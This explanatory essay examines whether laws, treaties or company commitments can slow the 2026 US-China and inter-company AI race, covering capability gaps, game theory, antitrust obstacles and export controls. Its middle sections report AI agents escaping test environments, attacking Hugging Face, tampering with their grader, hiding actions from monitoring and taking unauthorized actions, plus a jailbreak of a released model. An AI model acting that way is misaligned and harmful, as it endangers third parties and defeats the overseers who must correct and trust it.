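# Whether any institution can stop the AI race between the United States and China and between AI companies

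## What stopping the AI race would require

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The United States and China compete for the economic and military advantages that each expects from the technology, while the companies that train the leading models compete for customers, investors and researchers. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a *frontier company* is a company that trains such models. Governments, researchers and some of the companies themselves have proposed ways to slow or stop the race, from voluntary promises to a treaty. All of these proposals have to deal with the risk that whoever slows down alone will lose ground to the others.

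### Who is racing, and how far apart they are

The main American frontier companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides Chinese AI companies into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is another startup. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Most of the six publish their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, and no regulator can recall a downloaded copy.

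No American company keeps the lead for long. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. First place changed hands 17 times after February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. These figures track models rather than companies, so a company's lead can last longer if one of its models displaces another. It is fair to infer that the companies are a few months apart, though the figures don't measure that gap directly. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

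The gap between the two countries is more contested, largely because the estimates measure different things. Most analysts measure it by how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI put this lag at an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Epoch AI also gives a shorter figure, four months since January 2026, but that compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country.

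The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how difficult they are, much as exam designers do for students. On this scale, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, a model about eight months older. The benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report put it level with American models only two months old. CAISI belongs to one of the governments in the race, but its eight-month figure deserves more weight because it fixed its list of tests before it saw any results and included tasks that developers could not have trained on.

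The lag also varies by skill. When CAISI (2026) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, it matched an American model from the previous December in general ability and one from February in cyber capability. Assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, varied even more. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) described it as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to a count by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). British and American government testers also had it attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to the UK AISI / CAISI *Preliminary Assessment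 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Percentage gaps sound much smaller and are a poor guide to the time separating the two countries. Stanford University's AI Index gave a gap of 2.7%. The Next Web (2026) reported that this came from scores of 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one on Arena, a leaderboard built from people's votes between pairs of answers. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so a percentage of it means almost nothing. By the standard formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record.

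By late November, China's lag seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put it at up to nine months, as the US tightened access to rented chips and American companies made *distillation*, or training on their models' outputs, harder. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a range of six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

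All these figures are based on publicly available models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months. It also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely through distillation, cheaper second-hand training data and published ideas. This estimate is rough because it relies on a calculation from computing power and on scarce evidence about distillation. If it is even roughly right, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, which weakens Sacks's conclusion that "every month counts."

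### Pacing, a pause and a ban

People who call for AI to "slow down" may want any of three things. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it, for instance by limiting compute (the processing power used to train or run models) or by restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. A *pause* is a temporary halt to training more capable models. A *ban* is a lasting legal prohibition on building AI above some level of capability. The usual target is *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

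The difference matters because each aim requires different enforcement. Pacing requires continuous records of who used how much compute and for what, and a company that cheats slightly would be hard to tell apart from one that progressed faster through good engineering. A pause is easier to monitor because any large new training run violates it, but somebody has to decide when it ends, and companies and countries can stockpile chips and ideas in the meantime. A ban needs a threshold that will still make sense in ten years, when better methods have made the banned models cheaper to build.

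Holding back a finished model for safety tests is none of the three, because the company can keep training the successor during the delay, so capability grows at the same rate. ChinaTalk makes this distinction and adds that release delays may preserve the American lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

The political debate is often vaguer than this. El Financiero reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had backed some form of slowdown after a series of incidents with misbehaving AI, and that some companies had paused parts of their own work. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed willing to follow.

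### Five tests for any institution

Whichever aim a law, treaty or agency pursues, whether it can succeed depends on five things: legal authority, coverage of every country and company in the race, the ability to detect breaches, the ability to prevent or punish them, and the willingness to act.

Authority is the power to order a country or company in the race to slow down, rather than just ask it to. Fewer institutions have this power than it might seem. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that governments lack the legal power to examine companies' models independently or compel disclosure, and that the United Nations generally cannot override the political will of sovereign states on technology.

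An order to stop must also bind every developer that could take the lead. A US statute can bind OpenAI but not DeepSeek, and a Chinese directive has the opposite problem. Binding only some developers may be enough if the others cannot catch up while the order lasts. The case for the United States acting alone therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap between the two countries and on how much of China's progress relies on American work.

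The two governments are furthest from a deal on detection, which treaties call *verification*. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept inspections that would open confidential model weights and training processes to third parties. Domestic regulators are also poorly placed to detect violations, since most rely on what developers report or choose to show them. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while OpenAI's chief executive projected that a single future training run could cost $100 billion.

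*Enforcement* means preventing or punishing a breach, through fines, exclusion from a market, or control over the supply of advanced chips. A government can enforce rules on companies in its own territory. No court or police force has authority over both the United States and China, so a penalty for either would have to come from the other or from a coalition of states.

Finally, a body that passes the other four tests may still fail to act if nobody wants to use its powers. Chatham House sees little reason for Washington to accept international limits on an industry it could regulate at home if it chose to, and expects lasting rules to emerge only in response to a crisis.

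### A worked example

A simple game shows how these tests fit together. Two sides, A and B, each choose to race or slow down. The illustrative numbers show how much each side values the outcome, with A's payoff first. The left-hand version is a *prisoner's dilemma* and the right-hand version is a *stag hunt*.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A races, B slows | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
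| A slows, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between A and B, each side gains 1 by racing instead of slowing, whatever the other does. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed. Talking does not help, because a promise to slow does not change the payoffs.

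An institution that catches a racer with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F* reduces the average payoff from racing by *pF*, so slowing becomes the better choice once *pF* is greater than 1. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 2, which is more than a side's entire payoff when both race. With a 10% chance, it must exceed 10. Mistakenly punishing those who comply raises the required penalty further. If the institution catches half of all racers but also punishes a quarter of those who comply, racing increases the chance of punishment by only 25 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 4.

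In the stag hunt, both sides now value joint restraint most, perhaps because each has come to believe that a reckless sprint to superintelligence would endanger the winner too. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing gives A an average payoff of 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, and racing gives 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, so A does better by slowing when *q* is above one half. If A puts the chance at 40%, it races, and if B is equally doubtful, both sides get 2 even though both would prefer the 4 they would get by slowing together.

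If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, an institution must detect breaches often enough, and punish them severely enough, to outweigh the gain from racing. That gain could be enormous if the racers believe that the winner takes everything. A government could plausibly do this with its own companies, but it would be very hard for any body to do with two great powers. If the race is a stag hunt, the institution has to give each racer confidence that the others will stop, through inspections, shared records, or commitments that take effect on the same day. It doesn't need to punish anyone, although even a weak penalty helps. An expected penalty of 0.5 lowers the confidence required from 50% to 25%.

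If ChinaTalk is right that the US could slow without losing its lead, the American payoff for slowing alone is higher than 1. In a stag hunt, raising that payoff to 1.5 would lower the confidence the US needs that China will also slow to one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, the US would still be tempted to race if China slowed.

Much of the disagreement about whether a halt is feasible is over whether the winner would gain a strategic advantage that rivals could not match, which is how Chatham House describes the prize driving the competition. Leaders who believe in that prize will see an offer of joint restraint as a chance to pull ahead.

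### Whether the "race" is a story

Some critics think those leaders have been listening to interested parties. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* collects statements from 2017 to 2023 in which executives and officials used China as an argument against regulation at home. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg used it against privacy rules in 2018, and his colleague Sheryl Sandberg used it against breaking up large technology companies in 2019. In 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust law would help China, and their ties to the industry emerged a week later. By 2023 a US senator and a Palantir executive were using the argument against a pause in AI development.

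Anthropic, which sells frontier models, has argued that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The two governments describe the contest differently. Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the Trump administration treats AI as a race it can win, whereas Xi Jinping speaks of taking the lead and gaining advantages, and Chinese developers give less attention to AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks.

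A self-interested argument can still be correct. Chinese models trail American ones by only months, and China's policy calls AI a new focus of international competition. But forecasts that China will catch up have a poor record. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, predicted in 2017 that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025, yet Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The rhetoric also affects each side's estimate of *q*, which depends on what it believes about the other. A government that keeps hearing that its rival will never slow has little reason to slow first, even in a stag hunt.

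## The AI companies' own pauses in 2026

A frontier AI company can pause its own training without a law or treaty, and two did so in 2026. OpenAI halted part of its training in August and again in September. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks over the summer, and in November it delayed the start of its next model. Each company made these decisions alone and could reverse them alone. When the companies began to discuss slowing down together, antitrust law was an obstacle because it limits what competitors may agree to do.

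### From a weaker promise to the first pauses

Anthropic loosened its safety commitments in February 2026 by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists the safeguards the company intends to have ready as its models grow more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a lead is hard to achieve when the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks.

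By June, Anthropic was arguing that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI had published a different view the day before, saying that it wanted democratic governments to set the rules rather than private companies acting alone.

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, though not for a pause itself, because every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories did not all agree, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny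 Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident that same month. The company was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents escaped their isolated test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results,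 and stopped work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). AFP reported that GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on September 3.

Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traced the decision to two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.

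OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet, and some found ways to communicate across barriers that should have isolated them, the company said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and barred internet access. It resumed training on October 1 and announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

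Outsiders could confirm only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate the safety of AI models, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

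These pauses show that a company can stop frontier training soon after an accident. They are much weaker evidence that a company would stop without an accident, or stay stopped while a competitor pulled ahead. An eleven-day pause does a company little harm, and OpenAI itself decided what to fix and when it had fixed enough.

### Amodei's plan and what his rivals did

On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capability, for two reasons. First, he wrote that since roughly the summer AI had been advancing drastically faster because of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face made him fear that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds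 of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
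3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The plan calls for pacing rather than a pause, and Amodei said explicitly that it would not halt training. He thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed researchers could learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

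The replies were quick and mostly supportive. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same access for evaluators. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Elon Musk of xAI supported the proposal, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed another look. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also favored independent evaluators, but warned against leaving control to "a handful of entities". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American organizations of fearmongering, and China announced no plan to slow down.

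Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behavior, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he distinguished refusing to sell faster cars until they are safe from giving up on building better cars. This comparison supports holding back finished models, not pacing. He also overlooks people who are harmed by a model without having chosen to buy it, such as the people at Hugging Face whom OpenAI's agents attacked.

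New models also kept appearing despite support for pacing. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, less than three weeks after Hassabis praised the plan. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026), Google restricted initial access to the model, but this again limited release rather than training.

Anthropic went further at the end of November. It delayed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay, which states that no incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted to better protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model operates) and to improve *alignment*, which is how closely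 a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

This is the best evidence so far that a company will slow down without an accident forcing it to. Six weeks is almost as long as the median stay at the top of the Epoch AI index. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay used up between a tenth and a quarter of that lead, at least for Anthropic. But only Anthropic can vouch for the delay, because an outsider who saw the January start date could not tell how much of the wait was for safety and how much was for chips or engineering.

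Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help build the next one. The wait is aimed directly at recursive self-improvement, but it does not slow the pace much if each generation takes months to build. Its value depends on what the company looks for during the wait and whether a bad result would extend it.

In November, OpenAI made its own proposal for evolving limits on capability. Such limits would pace development, and someone would have to decide when to raise them and on what evidence. If each company decides for itself, it will tend to raise its limit whenever a competitor gets close.

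### Why rivals may not simply agree

Two companies that both want to slow down could in principle promise each other to do it, but this would be legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only to agreements, so Anthropic can postpone a model by itself without breaking it. If Anthropic and OpenAI both postpone because each has promised the other, they have an agreement between competitors. Courts can infer such an agreement from messages and behavior, even without a signed contract.

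The outcome then depends on how a court classifies the agreement. Courts treat price fixing and bare limits on output as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight warns that a plaintiff could describe a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, which would put it close to the agreements that are illegal whatever the motive. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have increased their legal risk by the way they talk. He told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and that the companies could have talked about joint safety protocols instead, with slower releases as a side effect.

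The companies' natural defense is that slower development is safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint of trade by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement to slow AI development because racing is dangerous seems to rest on a similar argument.

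David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end and that the doctrine of *ancillary restraints* protects them. Under that doctrine, competitors may accept a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. A shared testing program that required every participant to wait for its results might qualify. A bare promise to train more slowly would have a much weaker claim to protection because it serves no joint project.

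Common safety standards also carry a legal risk. Roger Alford, a law professor and former official of the same division, says competitors can also break the law by agreeing not to improve their products. Clubic gives the example of European carmakers that worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission imposed fines of about $1 billion. AI companies could therefore agree on a minimum standard of safety more easily than on a maximum.

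Private plaintiffs can also sue, and the law lets them recover three times their losses. By September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay, an antitrust suit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and four executives publicly praising the same essay is weak evidence of one.

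In the previous section's game, the law adds an expected penalty *pF* to slowing down together but not to racing. In the stag hunt, each side prefers joint restraint by a margin of 1, so an expected penalty above 1 would lead the companies to race even if each fully trusted the others.

### The request for an exemption

The companies saw this problem well before September. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within frontier companies that working together would invite antitrust scrutiny, and says Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had just raised as a possibility.

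The request grew after the September essay. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei as asking for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7 AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

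Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, told an audience in Washington that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business, a moat is whatever keeps new competitors out. His predecessor Lina Khan, who disagrees with the Trump administration on most other issues, also thought existing law was sufficient. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* found the same skepticism at the Justice Department. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier company that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law does not forbid it.

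The officials are probably right about most safety work, but their answer doesn't address the harder case of an agreement to pace AI development. The precedent Woodward had in mind is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates, which a pacing agreement would cover. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research, but gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

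A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. A favorable answer would help, but only Congress can stop a private lawsuit like September's. The matter was still open on November 17, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection or counts as ordinary safety cooperation.

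Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, reject the exemption as a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks until the US government takes the lead. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a broad exemption could also cover talks about prices and customers. A narrow exemption would be harder to abuse. Congress could limit it to caps on training, require a government official at every meeting, and have it expire after a fixed period.

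The FTC is also investigating the companies, apparently for different reasons. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency had opened an industry-wide probe that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the September essay cannot have prompted it. The probe concerns the safety of AI products rather than a possible cartel.

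### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The title reflects Trump's order to federal agencies, given the same day, to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The one-page document calls for four layers of control at each company. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. The company must monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in training and in use, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. It must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work. An "independent external auditor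 or evaluator" then makes its own assessment, and a committee of independent board members receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train. An auditor could report that every control works as intended while the company doubles its training runs. Amodei later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That comparison is fair for his first step, but the accord does nothing to advance his second, the only one that would slow anyone down.

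The companies choose the auditor under the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories promised to meet regularly and work out standards. Those meetings bring the main American competitors together, and the president's signature does not protect them from an antitrust suit if they discuss the pace of AI development.

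The accord itself sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes it as not legally enforceable, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Trump was also considering a ten-member committee on AI safety but did not say who would sit on it or what it would do.

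The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests one possible legal route. The FTC could punish a company that breaks its public promises, since the agency can act against businesses that deceive the public. The libertarian think tank likes this arrangement because the companies keep their flexibility and the government keeps some power over them. FTC enforcement would work best against obvious breaches, such as hiring no auditor at all, because it is hard to prove that controls were not "robust" or that a team was not "empowered".

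The accord also leaves out much of the race. No Chinese company signed, and Microsoft's Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Who checks the companies

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the last part of that advice is the problem. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that banks have supervisors because the government requires them and backs the requirement with the threat of large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the industry's own backers pay evaluators that much, their independence is doubtful, and if evaluators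 earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

The record so far partly supports this. METR and Redwood found serious weaknesses at OpenAI, so outsiders with access can detect things that a company has missed or would rather not publish. But companies can refuse that access, so evaluators cannot verify a pacing agreement that a company wants to escape. The blogger thezvi calls the promise of employee-like access excellent but finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered it, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic also decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, according to White.

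Other critics point to the companies' financial interests. Even before the September essay, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that more regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called the exemption request a pretext for a cartel. Anthropic was ranked first in September, and a slowdown that froze the rankings would benefit whichever company was ahead. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of $1 trillion or more. Karpf believes Amodei is sincerely worried, but notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

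The delay of Anthropic's next model fits this theory badly. A company trying to hold back its rivals would be unlikely to start by delaying only its own model, six weeks at a time, when those rivals were a few months behind. A cynic could answer that better security protects Anthropic's own secrets and that a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff. Amodei more or less agrees with the second point. He describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic adopts a safer practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it, and other companies copy the practice to compete for them. This can spread practices that help with recruiting, such as outside evaluations or published risk reports, but it is much less likely to spread a long delay, because a competitor that doesn't delay gains ground.

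Amodei calls a full halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. thezvi objects that the first reason counts only against a pause that leaves China out, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included every relevant party. A second objection, harder to test from outside, is that Amodei promises Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but does not explain how it would find out.

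The two men agree that the companies cannot manage this alone. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," and in the same essay he outlined a federal law with mandatory tests and limits on recursive self-improvement.

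## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Five months before Amodei asked for a new law, the US government had used an existing one to take two of his company's models off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department relied on *export control* law, which requires a government license to provide goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. No government had used its power over a frontier model so forcefully before. The order stopped people from using the two models but did not stop Anthropic or anyone else from training new ones.

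### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and blocked most requests that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak* for Fable 5, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute.

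Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so the rule also covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

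Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic shut them out too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Checking passports at login would not have solved the problem. The National Law Review explains that many businesses build models into their own software, which sends requests automatically on behalf of employees in several countries. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone.

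After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

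In return, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter included no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

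### How serious the jailbreak was

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account with the government's, as given by David Sacks. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In his view, the jailbreak provided the "operability of a cyber weapon", and export controls were a last resort.

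Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. It said the company had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same ones. The Amazon researchers had also gotten Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, which every other model Anthropic tested could do too.

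One of those models was Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreign spies from getting something they could already get from a Chinese company. The company had an interest in this result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat Anthropic's tests. The government described its assessment only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the government's testing office.

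Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The order also raised doubts about the government's motives. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to break with Anthropic. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. An order that restricts only one company for a weakness its rivals share mostly changes which company leads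 the race.

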